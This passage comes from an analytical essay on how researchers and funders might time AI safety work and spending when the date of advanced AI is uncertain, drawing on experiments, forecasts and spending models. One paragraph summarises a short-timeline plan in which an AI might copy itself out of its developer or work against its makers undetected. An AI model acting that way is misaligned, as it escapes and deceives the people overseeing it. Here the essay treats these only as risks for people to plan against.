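A later experiment, reported in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), tested whether a warning halfway through can help a group give enough. Groups of six contributed money over ten rounds towards a threshold that could be anywhere from $0 to $240. After the fifth round, some groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Learning the wider range made no significant difference. Learning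 the narrower one raised average contributions from $101 to $124, and 70% of those groups gave at least $120, the average threshold, compared with 30% of groups given no warning. With ten groups of each kind, the difference in how many reached $120 could be due to chance, but the increase in contributions after the warning probably wasn't.

These results apply most directly to uncertainty about how much safety work is enough. Nobody knows that to within a factor of ten, let alone within 10%, so companies that each hope others will pay for the work will probably do too little. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues found that uncertainty did the most harm when players didn't know the probabilities, and nobody knows them for AI either. They also found that it helped if players showed early that they were willing to contribute.

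An unknown date seems to have a different effect. In *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) told 41 groups of six exactly how much they needed to give, but only some groups knew that they had ten rounds to do it. For others, the game had a one in three chance of ending after each round from the eighth onwards. For the rest, it had a one in five chance of ending after each round from the sixth onwards. The average length was ten rounds in all three versions.

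| End of the game | Groups that reached the target | Players in successful groups who gave exactly half their money |
|---|---|---|
| Known, round 10 | 8 of 12 | 44% |
| Unknown, from round 8 | 9 of 14 | 31% |
| Unknown, from round 6 | 7 of 15 | 19% |

Players who didn't know the date gave earlier, and successful groups reached the target by about round 8 instead of round 10. They also shared the burden less equally, and players in successful groups tended to give more when others had just given more. The differences in success rates were not statistically significant, but with so few groups the study could easily have missed a real fall from 67% to 47%.

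The closest experiment doesn't support the idea that an unknown date by itself destroys cooperation, and it suggests that people may respond by starting sooner. But unlike AI developers, the players knew exactly how much was enough and the odds of the game ending in each round. They also couldn't profit by bringing the end of the game closer, the way a company does by building more capable AI.

### Dates that some people know better than others

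The deadline is uncertain partly because nobody knows it and partly because companies keep what they do know to themselves. Yudkowsky argued that the timing of an invention depends on the people who know the most, while most forecasters know only what the average expert does. For example, once Fermi joined the project, he could see that a working reactor was close, but most of the world learned about atomic weapons from headlines about Hiroshima.

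METR's report on Anthropic gives an idea of how much secrecy affects estimates of the deadline. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably say there had been one sudden jump and no general acceleration. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. Outsiders therefore had a worse estimate of the deadline than insiders, even though both could follow the same public benchmarks.

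Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR was allowed to disclose the removals. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help outsiders judge whether the acceleration will continue. In a statement on the redactions, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR said that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal when so much is at stake. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies, as NDTV notes, but it depends on them for access.

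Publishing everything would still not have revealed the date. According to the same statement, much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. Secrecy widens the range of dates outsiders have to consider, but insiders also have to consider a wide range.

### Could a known date make things worse?

More information can't harm a single planner who uses it sensibly, since the planner can always ignore it, but it can do harm when rivals get it too. If everyone learned that AGI would be possible in ten years, companies and governments that had doubted it might invest much more to get there first. Suppose this brought the deadline forward by two years, while knowing the date saved safety researchers one year of misdirected work. They would then have one year less of useful research time than if nobody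 had learned the date.

McCandlish defended the redactions on similar grounds, but the worry about helping others go faster is a reason to withhold methods rather than dates. METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving without revealing the methods behind the improvement. The estimate alone could still encourage competitors, but by November 2026 the leading companies were already investing about as fast as they could, so it was probably less likely to start a race than it would have been ten years earlier.

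A known date might also encourage delay. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite theoretical models in which players who know when the disaster will come put off contributing. In their own experiment, groups that knew the date reached the target only in the last round, and those that failed always came very close. Falling slightly short was as bad as contributing nothing, and a control solution that is nearly ready when the first uncorrectable system arrives may likewise be no better than none.

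The effect of a known date would depend on what the leading developers expected to happen then. If they all thought the first uncorrectable system would be a disaster for its makers too, they would be in a similar position to the students who knew they needed 150 chips, and each would benefit from an agreement to stop in time. If some thought they could control the system and gain a decisive advantage from it, the date would give them a reason to hurry.

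## How should work be spread over time when the deadline is unknown?

Whether researchers and funders should do something now or leave it for later depends largely on the kind of work. Recruiting people who could research a particular danger is more useful the earlier it happens, while the research itself tends to be more useful the closer the danger is. But anything left for later may come too late if the deadline turns out to be early.

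### Ord's case for leaving research until later

In his 2014 essay on the timing of safety work, Ord imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe. She may then learn that AI wasn't the main danger, that she worked on the wrong part of the AI problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord calls the cause nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the less people know about what form it will take and what would help. If she had waited, she could have chosen a more useful problem to work on.

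Some other kinds of work are worth more early. Course setting means working out what the field should be doing and getting it to change direction, and the sooner it changes, the longer it spends going the right way. Self-improvement, such as taking a degree or making an organisation more efficient, pays off every year afterwards if it lasts and takes little upkeep. Growth means using today's work to get more work later, by investing money or by recruiting. Ord thought an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. (Serial depth is a reason to start some research early too.)

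Ord guessed, without calculating, that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much as the later research. On those figures, an hour of recruiting in 2014 would be worth a hundred hours of research that year. He allowed for exceptions, since early research can show whether a danger is real, make the subject respectable among academics or help to raise money. In those cases, though, the research is valuable mainly because it helps with direction or growth.

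Events since then fit parts of this. Many researchers in the 2010s prepared for systems quite unlike today's language models, as one would expect from nearsightedness. Technical safety staff grew by about 21% a year. If existing staff had recruited all the new staff, one extra researcher in 2014 would have become about ten by 2026 (1.21^12 ≈ 9.8). Much of the growth probably had other causes, such as the release of ChatGPT, so one extra researcher probably led to fewer than ten.

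Ord recommended more work on direction, skills and growth "over the next decade", and more direct research in the decades after that, because human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away according to surveys at the time. That decade ended in 2024, so someone who accepted his whole argument would have shifted towards direct research by now even if forecasts had not changed.

### Why an early deadline makes each hour worth more

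Ord later added a note to the essay about an argument from Cotton-Barratt that he had missed, which is that some direct research should happen sooner than nearsightedness suggests, as a hedge against the danger coming early. People don't know when the danger will come. If it comes early, the field will have done little work by then, because the amount of work per year is growing. One more hour would then have made more difference, because each extra unit of work achieves less than the one before.

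Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a formula. If a problem's difficulty is log-uniform, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work, r. The value of one more unit of work is the slope of that curve:

gain in the chance of success = k ÷ r

The constant k depends only on how wide the range of possible difficulties is. In the earlier example, where 5,000 researcher-years of work have failed to produce a solution and a solution needs at most 1,000,000, k is 1 ÷ ln(200), or about 0.19. An extra 100 researcher-years raise the chance of success by 0.19 percentage points if the total at the deadline would otherwise be 10,000, but by only 0.019 points if the total would otherwise be 100,000.

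Cotton-Barratt then compared work aimed at AI arriving "soon", within 20 years, with work aimed at AI arriving "later", 20 to 70 years away. The value of a unit of work is the probability of the scenario, times how relevant today's work is to it, times the gain above. Dividing one value by the other gives:

value (soon ÷ later) = probability (soon ÷ later) × relevance (soon ÷ later) × total work (later ÷ soon)

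The last ratio is inverted because each unit of work is worth less when more total work is done. Nearsightedness affects relevance, where it favours early scenarios, because people have a better idea of what would help with the AI of the next 20 years than with later AI.

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied guesses for each ratio. The last row is for a second model, described below.

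| Ratio | Guesses | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, later to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the result is:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

The typical guess was that late AI was between four and five times as likely as early AI, but an extra unit of work on the early scenarios was worth about three times as much as one on the late scenarios.

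This assumes that work today has no effect on how much work other people do later, which Cotton-Barratt thought was wrong. The second model goes to the other extreme and assumes that work attracts more work, so the total grows exponentially from whatever people have done so far. Adding 1% to the past total then leaves the total 1% higher whenever the deadline comes. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1% is always worth the same, so future work drops out of the calculation and what matters is how large a share one unit adds to past work. The median guess was that the later scenarios had received three times as much work, so a unit aimed at the early ones adds three times as large a share:

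0.22 × 3 = 0.66

On this model the later scenarios are about one and a half times as valuable. Growth can continue for decades without levelling off, which raises their value. Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

The guesses differ so much that neither figure means much by itself. In the direct model, combining the lowest guesses gives 0.12 and the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither kind of work is worth several orders of magnitude more than the other, that a very good opportunity in one can beat an ordinary one in the other, and that there is a weak case for doing more about early AI. Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people were neglecting early AI for fear of looking silly.

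### With a higher chance of an early deadline

The probability ratio has changed a lot since 2015. If we set it to 1 as an illustration, the direct model gives 1 × 1.5 × 10 = 15 and the growth model gives 1 × 3 = 3, so both now favour the early scenarios. The growth model favours them whenever the probability ratio is above a third. A ratio of 1 isn't extreme. "Soon" originally meant by 2035, and even Ord's very broad forecast, with its median of 2038, would give a ratio near 1. The forecasts by Lifland and colleagues would give a much higher ratio.

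The other ratios will have changed, however. In the earlier example, with deadlines 5 and 15 years away, a field that stays at 1,000 people does twice as much work in total by the later deadline as by the earlier one. If the field doubles every two years, it does 28 times as much. Different views about growth could therefore explain most of the spread between the guesses of 1.4 and 30. If AI systems do most of the research, the total for a late deadline could be far larger still, and an hour of human research today would matter even less in that case.

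Uncertainty about how much work other people will do also raises the value of extra work, because the formula uses the average of 1 ÷ r. If the total is equally likely to be 5,000 or 50,000 researcher-years, the average total is 27,500, but one more unit is worth as much as if the total were certain to be about 9,100.

An invented example can combine this with Ord's guesses. Suppose an hour of well-aimed research shortly before a late deadline is worth 1. If the deadline is late, an hour spent today is worth 0.1 on research and 10 on recruiting. If the deadline is early, recruits arrive too late to help. An hour of research today is then worth 10, because the field does only a tenth as much work in total and the dangerous systems are close enough to study.

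| Chance that the deadline is early | Value of an hour of research today | Value of an hour of recruiting today |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 10 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 8 |
| 50% | 5.05 | 5 |
| 80% | 8.02 | 2 |

Even a one-in-five chance of an early deadline cuts recruiting's advantage from a hundred to one to about four to one. The example understates the value of recruiting that pays off quickly, such as persuading an experienced engineer to change jobs, but it is more accurate for slow preparations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that many of the preparations it describes may not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines.

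In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind openly chose which research to cover based on an uncertain deadline. It wanted an "anytime" approach that developers could put in place if AGI came before 2030, so it concentrated on safeguards that fit the way companies build AI now and left more foundational work out of scope. That is sensible for one company's plan, but if every group made the same choice, nobody would be preparing for a late deadline.

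Better tools are another possible reason to wait, and AI is now one of those tools. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) analyses a developer that will pause once, for a fixed number of months, to do extra safety research, and has to choose when. If it pauses later, it has stronger models to work with, and its findings have less time to go out of date. Waiting is worthwhile only if stronger models make the research more productive and early findings would have lost some of their value; otherwise, the developer should pause earlier. Findings about one particular model probably go out of date quickly, while a general theory of why training produces certain goals probably doesn't, so the case for starting early is stronger for theory.

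### Spreading money over an unknown number of years

Funders face a similar choice about money, which can earn a return while they wait. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) offers a simple rule. Early donations can have compounding effects and late ones can draw on better information, so a donor who can't tell which matters more might give the same amount every year until AI makes the money irrelevant. That means giving 20% of the starting sum each year if five years are left, or 10% if ten are left. A donor who thinks the two timelines are equally likely can put half the money into each plan, giving 15% of the starting sum in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five.

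Applied to the first section's invented deadlines (5, 15 and 30 years, with chances of 40%, 35% and 25%), the rule gives:

- 11.2% of the starting sum a year for the first 5 years
- 3.2% a year for the next 10
- 0.8% a year for the last 15

A donor who planned for the average deadline, just under 15 years, would give only 6.8% a year at first. With a more realistic spread of dates around a median of seven years, Dickens calculates about 20% in the first year and less each year after that. The rule allocates money by probability alone, so it leaves out investment returns and Cotton-Barratt's reason for favouring early deadlines.

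### The 2022 spending model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a much more detailed model. In their model, a single funder controls all the money for AI safety and decides each year how much to keep and how much to spend on research and on influence. Research means technical knowledge, trained people and safe models. Influence means the ability to affect how companies develop AI, whether through personal contacts or policy.

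Spending adds to these two stocks with diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research budget produces 23% more new research, and doubling the influence budget produces 15% more influence. Research also loses 3% of its value a year, while influence loses half its value in under three years, for example when the companies that listened to the funder fall behind others.

The two stocks together give a level of preparedness, S, and the chance of success if AGI arrives at a given moment is an S-shaped function of it:

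Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

Here S₀ is the level at which the chance is 50%, and l sets how steep the curve is. Early spending achieves little, later spending helps a lot, and further spending adds little once success is likely. Under log-uniform difficulty, by contrast, every doubling of total work is worth the same. The overall chance of success is calculated with the same kind of sum as in the first section, with later successes discounted by 2% a year because some other disaster might happen first. A computer searches for the spending schedule that maximizes the total.

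The table shows the resulting spending up to 2030, as an approximate share of capital per year. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean a 25%, 10% and 4% chance of success, respectively, if AGI had arrived immediately.

| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures for some of the hard cases elsewhere in their text. They estimated that funders were actually spending at most 3%.

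A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near and slower spending if it is far off, because of the S-shaped curve. With little time left, the funder has to spend nearly everything to reach the steep part before AGI arrives, but if AGI is decades away, the funder can let the money grow and reach the steep part later.

The best schedule usually raised the chance of success by a proportional 5% to 15% over spending only the investment returns. A 15% gain, for example, turns a 20% chance into 23%. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the gain ranged from under 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median to 39% in the medium case with a 2030 median.

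In a less publicised simulation, which used ranges instead of single guesses for nearly all the model's inputs, the best fixed rate was only 4% to 6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% after that. The simulation used few samples, but it suggests that the 35% figure applies only to people who are fairly sure that the timeline is short and the problem is hard.

In an alternative version of the model, the field saves or spends its capacity, which includes skills, trust and people as well as money. This version is closer to Ord's question, and its results fit his view better. Even with a median AGI date of 2030, the best plan used only 5% to 10% of capacity a year on immediate work, and with later medians it used 3% or less. The best plan also left the heaviest spending until after the most likely year for AGI, because capacity was growing faster than the chance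 of AGI in each later year was falling. One reader wondered whether such an odd result showed the model was wrong. The result does depend heavily on capacity continuing to grow.

### What a fire alarm was worth in the model

Cook and Corlouer also tested what would happen if the funder learned exactly when AGI would arrive. With six months' notice, in which the funder could spend 10% of the remaining money, the overall chance of success rose by 36%. With a year's notice and 20% of the money, it rose by 56%. A 20% chance of success would therefore become about 27% with six months' notice and 31% with a year's. The previous section gave reasons to doubt that any such warning will come.

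The figures are unreliable. Trammell pointed out that the value of spending after the alarm depends on whether one counts the money in millions or billions, which should make no difference. The model raises research spending to the power of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, which was meant to make late spending less productive. For $500 million, counted as 500, the results are 6.5 before the alarm and 1.4 after it, as intended. Counted as 0.5 billion, they are 0.81 and 0.97, so late spending comes out as more productive. Cook replied that the main results assumed no alarm and used millions, but called the alarm part "subtly problematic" and did not recompute it.

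The effect of a possible alarm on earlier spending is also uncertain. In the published runs, the prospect of an alarm made it best to spend faster beforehand, perhaps because the extra help at the end made it possible to reach the steep part of the curve. Cook later wrote that if there are many good ways to spend money after an alarm, the main recommended spending rates are probably too high.

### Inputs that have changed since 2022

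Cook and Corlouer's inputs are now mostly out of date. Their short-timeline case had a median of 2030, and many recent forecasts are earlier than that. They estimated the capital for AI safety at $4 billion or more, assuming this was roughly 15% of the $32 billion they attributed to the effective altruism movement. More than half of that $32 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt within weeks of publication.

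Funding has since grown far beyond what was lost. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reports committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million, almost as much as the $365 million that Cook and Corlouer thought the entire field had spent up to 2022.

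Much more money may follow. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* puts the philanthropic assets of Anthropic's donors and the OpenAI Foundation at perhaps $400 billion. Coefficient Giving's chief executive told Semafor in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that spending 10% of that a year would come to around $40 billion. That money is for all causes, not just AI safety, and the amount depends on how much Anthropic and OpenAI are worth.

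In the model, shorter timelines raised the best spending rate in every case. A funder with ten times as much capital also did best by spending a much larger share of it each year, because it could now reach the steep part of the curve.

### How well the assumptions hold up

The model has about 40 inputs, nearly all of them guesses, and some span wide ranges. Cook and Corlouer's estimate of how fast influence fades runs from about 15% a year to almost completely within a year. But only large errors in the forecast date matter much. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, compared a forecast with a 2027 median to one with a 2039 median. Correcting a near-certain belief in the wrong forecast raised the chance of success by 20% to 40%, while moving from 40% to 60% confidence in the earlier forecast changed very little. A funder who takes both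 forecasts seriously therefore needn't revise the budget with every new one.

The assumption of fixed returns looks weaker. The model assumes that returns on research money diminish at the same rate every year, but in 2026 the shortage seems to be of people who can decide where the money should go. *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money usually goes unspent for another year. The post was written to attract applicants, but Coefficient Giving's account of its own spending also names staff time as its main limit. If that is right, the most valuable early spending is on what Ord called growth, even with a near deadline, because a grantmaker can be useful within months.

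Another simplification is that the funder's choices don't affect the deadline. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) calculates that a developer that would otherwise finish its AI in 18 months would take 4.1 months longer if it halved its capability research. Moving computing power from capability research to safety research therefore gives safety researchers some extra time as well as some knowledge, and a model with a fixed deadline leaves out the extra time.

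The least realistic assumption is probably that there is a single funder. Trammell argued that if a donor controls only part of the money, the problem becomes a game in which each donor's best plan depends on how the others respond. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, another spending model, also assumes a single funder and lets spending change only once a decade, which is too coarse for deadlines a few years away. Cook thought one funder was a fair approximation because people worried about AI risk share a goal. That was more plausible in 2022, when a few donors supplied most of the money.

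Donors who share a goal can still disagree completely about timing. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that large donors should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion, when AI is rapidly improving itself, and not before it. They think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times by then, and that AI workers would remove the difficulty of hiring. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested a large donor might give about 5% of a philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, and argues for 30% to 50%. (Carol N was writing for Manifund, a funding platform that would gain from faster giving.)

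Carol N's main argument is that waiting may shrink a donor's share of total funding. Someone who gives $1 billion now might supply half of the year's funding. If they wait until the money has grown tenfold, so will everybody else's, and $10 billion might then be 1% of a trillion-dollar year. This assumes that each year has its own supply of good projects, which a donor can't save for later. If only the total spent by the deadline counts, as in Cotton-Barratt's direct model, $10 billion spent before the deadline is better than $1 billion spent now, however much other people give. But organisations need time to hire and plan, and Coefficient Giving says that money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

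Diminishing returns also weaken the case for waiting. Under the returns that Cook and Corlouer assumed, ten times as much money in a single year buys only about twice as much research (10^0.3 ≈ 2). Waiting for a tenfold gain is therefore worthwhile only if the money has more than a 50% chance of still being useful when the donor spends it. For a hundredfold gain, the chance must be above 25%. AI workers might make returns diminish more slowly. If the exponent were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the threshold for a tenfold gain would fall to about 25%. MacAskill himself worries that giving well on a huge scale may depend on a long series of real-world lessons that AI labour cannot speed up.

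MacAskill is also concerned with more than the control problem. According to Carol N, he thinks that futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, so money could still do a lot of good after the danger of losing control has passed. But money meant for the control problem has to arrive before the first system that people can't correct. If that system appears early in the intelligence explosion, a donor who waited for the explosion to begin may have only a few months to spend everything.

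## Which deadline should a researcher or funder plan for?

A donor who saves everything for the intelligence explosion is in effect planning for a single date, and so is a researcher who drops every project longer than a year. Some writers recommend deliberately planning for an early date, because people would have the least time to prepare for it. Ord recommends planning for the whole range of credible dates. Researchers at the think tank Forethought would also consider how much difference work could make if a given date proved correct, which they call leverage.

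### Treating the 10% date as the deadline

Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, argues that because everyone's life is at stake, forecasters should quote the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, rather than the median date they usually quote. People should treat that earlier date as the deadline for a global treaty banning superintelligence. Colbourn read the forecasts in January as giving a 10% chance of AGI within the year, and thought people would be doing far more if astronomers gave the same odds of aliens landing.

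Readers mostly objected to the date. It was based on forecasts about AI systems that could pass certain tests, including the maths section of a college entrance exam and an old video game. One reader pointed out that somebody could train a single model to pass them all without making anything dangerous. Colbourn replied that such a system could do AI research and so improve itself, and added that step to the argument. The reader answered that it would then make more sense to forecast automated research directly, as the AI Futures Project does. The year is almost over with no sign of an AI system that people can't correct, but a 10% forecast left a 90% chance that none would appear.

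Colbourn's rule could still be right about other dates. A plan ready by the 10% date has a 90% chance of being in time, and one ready by the median date has a 50% chance, so the later plan is better if it is more than 1.8 times as likely to work. Five more years of negotiation might not improve a treaty that much, but five more years of research could improve a theory of alignment that much if the quick version has very little chance of working.

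Someone who reapplies the rule every year may never start a long project. Suppose the chance of AGI is always 10% a year. The 10% date is then always one year away, so this person only ever starts one-year projects. There is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that ten years pass without AGI. They would then have finished ten short projects without starting any of the longer ones they turned out to have time for.

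Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, drew a more modest conclusion from the same percentage. Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo Research, expected AI to be able to replace a top researcher at an AI company by about 2027. Hobbhahn argued that people with later median estimates should still give this more than a 10% chance, so there should be a plan for it. This argument calls for one good plan for the early date, and other people can still prepare for later dates.

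Hobbhahn imagined a company that believes it will build AGI by 2027 and promises to follow any plan it is given, as long as the plan delays it by no more than three months. Hobbhahn thought the public plans at the time were far too sparse to give such a company. He asked others for better ones, and asked AI companies to publish their own, leaving out any secrets, so that outsiders could criticise them.

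Hobbhahn's own attempt at a plan had two minimum goals. By the time AI can replace a top researcher, the company must have secured its models so well that neither a thief nor the model itself can copy them out. The first AI system that greatly speeds up alignment research must also not be working against its makers without being caught. Hobbhahn compared the plan to giving a car brakes without considering seat belts or airbags. It assumed that, with two or three years left, there would be no scientific breakthrough, no treaty and no new kind of AI, and that no company would be willing to stop.

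Colbourn and Hobbhahn both plan for an early deadline but recommend very different things. Colbourn assumes that nobody will solve alignment in time and asks for a treaty, while Hobbhahn assumes that there will be no treaty and asks for better security and monitoring. An early deadline rules out slow projects, but people still have to judge which quick ones are most likely to work. A plan that starts from Hobbhahn's assumption about governments leaves out anything that would help them respond well if they did get involved.

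### Planning for the whole range

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought), Ord argues against planning around any single date. He splits Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will match top experts into US presidential terms: 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. By this forecast, the next term is the most likely, but someone who prepared only for it would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

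Ord expects some government ministers to respond to expert disagreement by choosing the date that suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

Ord warns that the uncertainty probably won't clear until events are already under way, when people will have time only for crude emergency measures. Anyone who waits for the experts to agree will therefore probably be left with only those measures. METR's November report is a partial counterexample, since it changed many forecasts before the event. But if the new forecasts are right, the change came only about a year ahead, too late to begin most of the slow work Ord has in mind.

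In his interview with Wiblin, he used the volcano again to illustrate planning for two dates. The town needs an evacuation plan because an eruption within a year would leave no time to build anything. It should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, because it would have time to build them if the eruption were ten years away. If it only plans an evacuation and the volcano doesn't erupt for ten years, it will have wasted time it could have spent on the earthworks.

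Ord thinks governments and academics do far too little to prepare for an early arrival. He worries that some people who already work on AI risk may be making the opposite mistake, betting on an early date rather than just hedging against one. They probably undervalue work that takes five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field, finishing a PhD or rising through a government department. Ord's own example of such work is Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate much more to charity. Seventeen years later, it had more than 10,000 members.

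His clearest calculation is about writing a book. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting the time to plan it, sell it to a publisher, write it, wait for publication and let people read it. Ord gives AI that could take over the world a one in five chance of arriving in that time. If a late book is worth nothing, then:

expected value = value if in time × chance of being in time = 100% × 0.8 = 80%

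Ord had stopped considering writing another book because he thought it was too late, but this changed his mind. A 20% loss is small compared with the usual difference between a good project and a mediocre one.

The 80% is slightly too high, because it applies only if all of the book's influence arrives in year 5. If the influence instead arrives evenly between year 5 and year 12, when Ord's estimated chance of being in time has fallen to 50%, the book keeps about 65% of its value. Ord also considers that direct work is worth more while few people are doing it, which can matter more than the risk of finishing late. After accounting for all this, he guesses that someone's best option will still be best about half the time if it takes 5 to 10 years to pay off.

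If the deadline is late, the world will also have changed by then. By 2035, different companies could be leading, AI could be built by a different method, China could be making its own advanced chips, and the public could be angry about unemployment. Ord would therefore put less effort into work that suits only today's companies and politicians, and would be slower to give up principles to please them. Some projects are worthwhile only if the deadline is late. Ord sees no point in starting a European alternative to American AI if only two years remain, but thinks it could be the most important project of all if there are ten.

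### Weighing each date by leverage

Ord's approach doesn't specify how much effort each part of the range should get. People often argue that early dates deserve extra effort because fewer people are preparing for them and the danger is greater. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from Forethought, questions this. It compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

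In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies reaches human-level AI first, there is no binding international agreement, and little time remains to use that AI for safety work before superintelligence. By 2035, governments and businesses have had years to get used to AI, progress after automation is probably slower, and China has a substantial chance of being ahead. By 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead.

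Forethought then defines the value of work that reduces the risk of an AI takeover:

value of the work = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover

Most people who argue about timelines consider only the reduction in risk. Two Forethought researchers each guessed four probabilities for each scenario to estimate the value of the future. In the results below, one researcher's guess is before the slash and the other's is after it.

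| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Their values don't go wrong later, and they can strike bargains with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
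| Product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

The future comes out as worth about 30% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one on the first set of guesses, and about 50% more on the second. The 2045 scenario is worse than 2035 mainly because authoritarian governments are more likely to be in control by then. (Forethought gives 0.14 instead of 0.16 for the first product in the last column, but the four guesses multiply to 0.16, and 2035 comes out best either way.)

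Every number in the table is a guess, and the researchers call some of them "illegible guesses". The products they calculate differ by a factor of four or five, though their ratios between scenarios are closer. They admit that they could easily have ranked the 2027 scenario first on another day. The calculation also assumes that nearly all the value lies in reaching one of the best possible futures. Someone who thinks all futures in which people stay in control are about equally valuable would drop the 30–50% adjustment, and many people who work on the control problem probably hold a similar view.

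If the adjustment is right, a person who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should work on the 2027 one instead only if they could cut the risk there by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought thinks well-informed researchers and policy experts who can start at once might meet this condition, and should concentrate on early dates. It advises funders to aim nearer to 2035, because they probably don't meet it. Nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two, since organisations need time to hire and train people, whereas a slower transition might let donors pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research and that people can still control. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should tentatively aim for 2045, since their work matters only if there is no takeover and the chance of avoiding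 one is higher by then.

This advice deliberately leaves out how likely each scenario is. To set priorities, a planner has to multiply each scenario's leverage by its probability, as in Cotton-Barratt's model. That model compared early and late AI but did not include whether the future would be better in one case than the other.

### What the November forecasts change

Probability changed most during 2026. Suppose that in January a funder gave the 2027 scenario a 10% chance and the 2035 scenario 30%, and thought the future would be worth 1.4 times as much in the second. If the funder could cut takeover risk by 1 point in the 2035 scenario, work on the 2027 scenario would have needed to cut risk there by 4.2 points to deserve the same priority (0.3 × 1.4 ÷ 0.1). If the funder now gives the 2027 scenario a 40% chance, a cut of about 1.05 points is enough. The advice to aim for 2035 would then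 depend almost entirely on whether the funder could achieve anything in the 13 months left.

The book also looks worse if top-expert-dominating AI sets the deadline. Lifland and colleagues put the chance that such AI arrives before 2028 at 35–65%, so a book that takes five years would keep at most 35–65% of its value, and probably much less because the risk continues after 2027. It would have to be at least 1.5 to 2.9 times as valuable as work that has its effect immediately, compared with 1.25 times on Ord's forecast.

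Some people think these forecasts moved too far. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's report is evidence only about automating AI research, and that AI which can do this research might still get stuck on other tasks for lack of data. This is a good reason to expect superintelligence later, but a weaker reason to plan for a later deadline, because people may need a solution by the time AI takes over AI research.

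Tadepalli's other arguments affect that date. Anthropic has probably given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which could explain a large part of its faster progress. Tadepalli also calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade-off, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. But the question compared new models with an older one, so the estimate leaves out the older model's contribution. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is widening.

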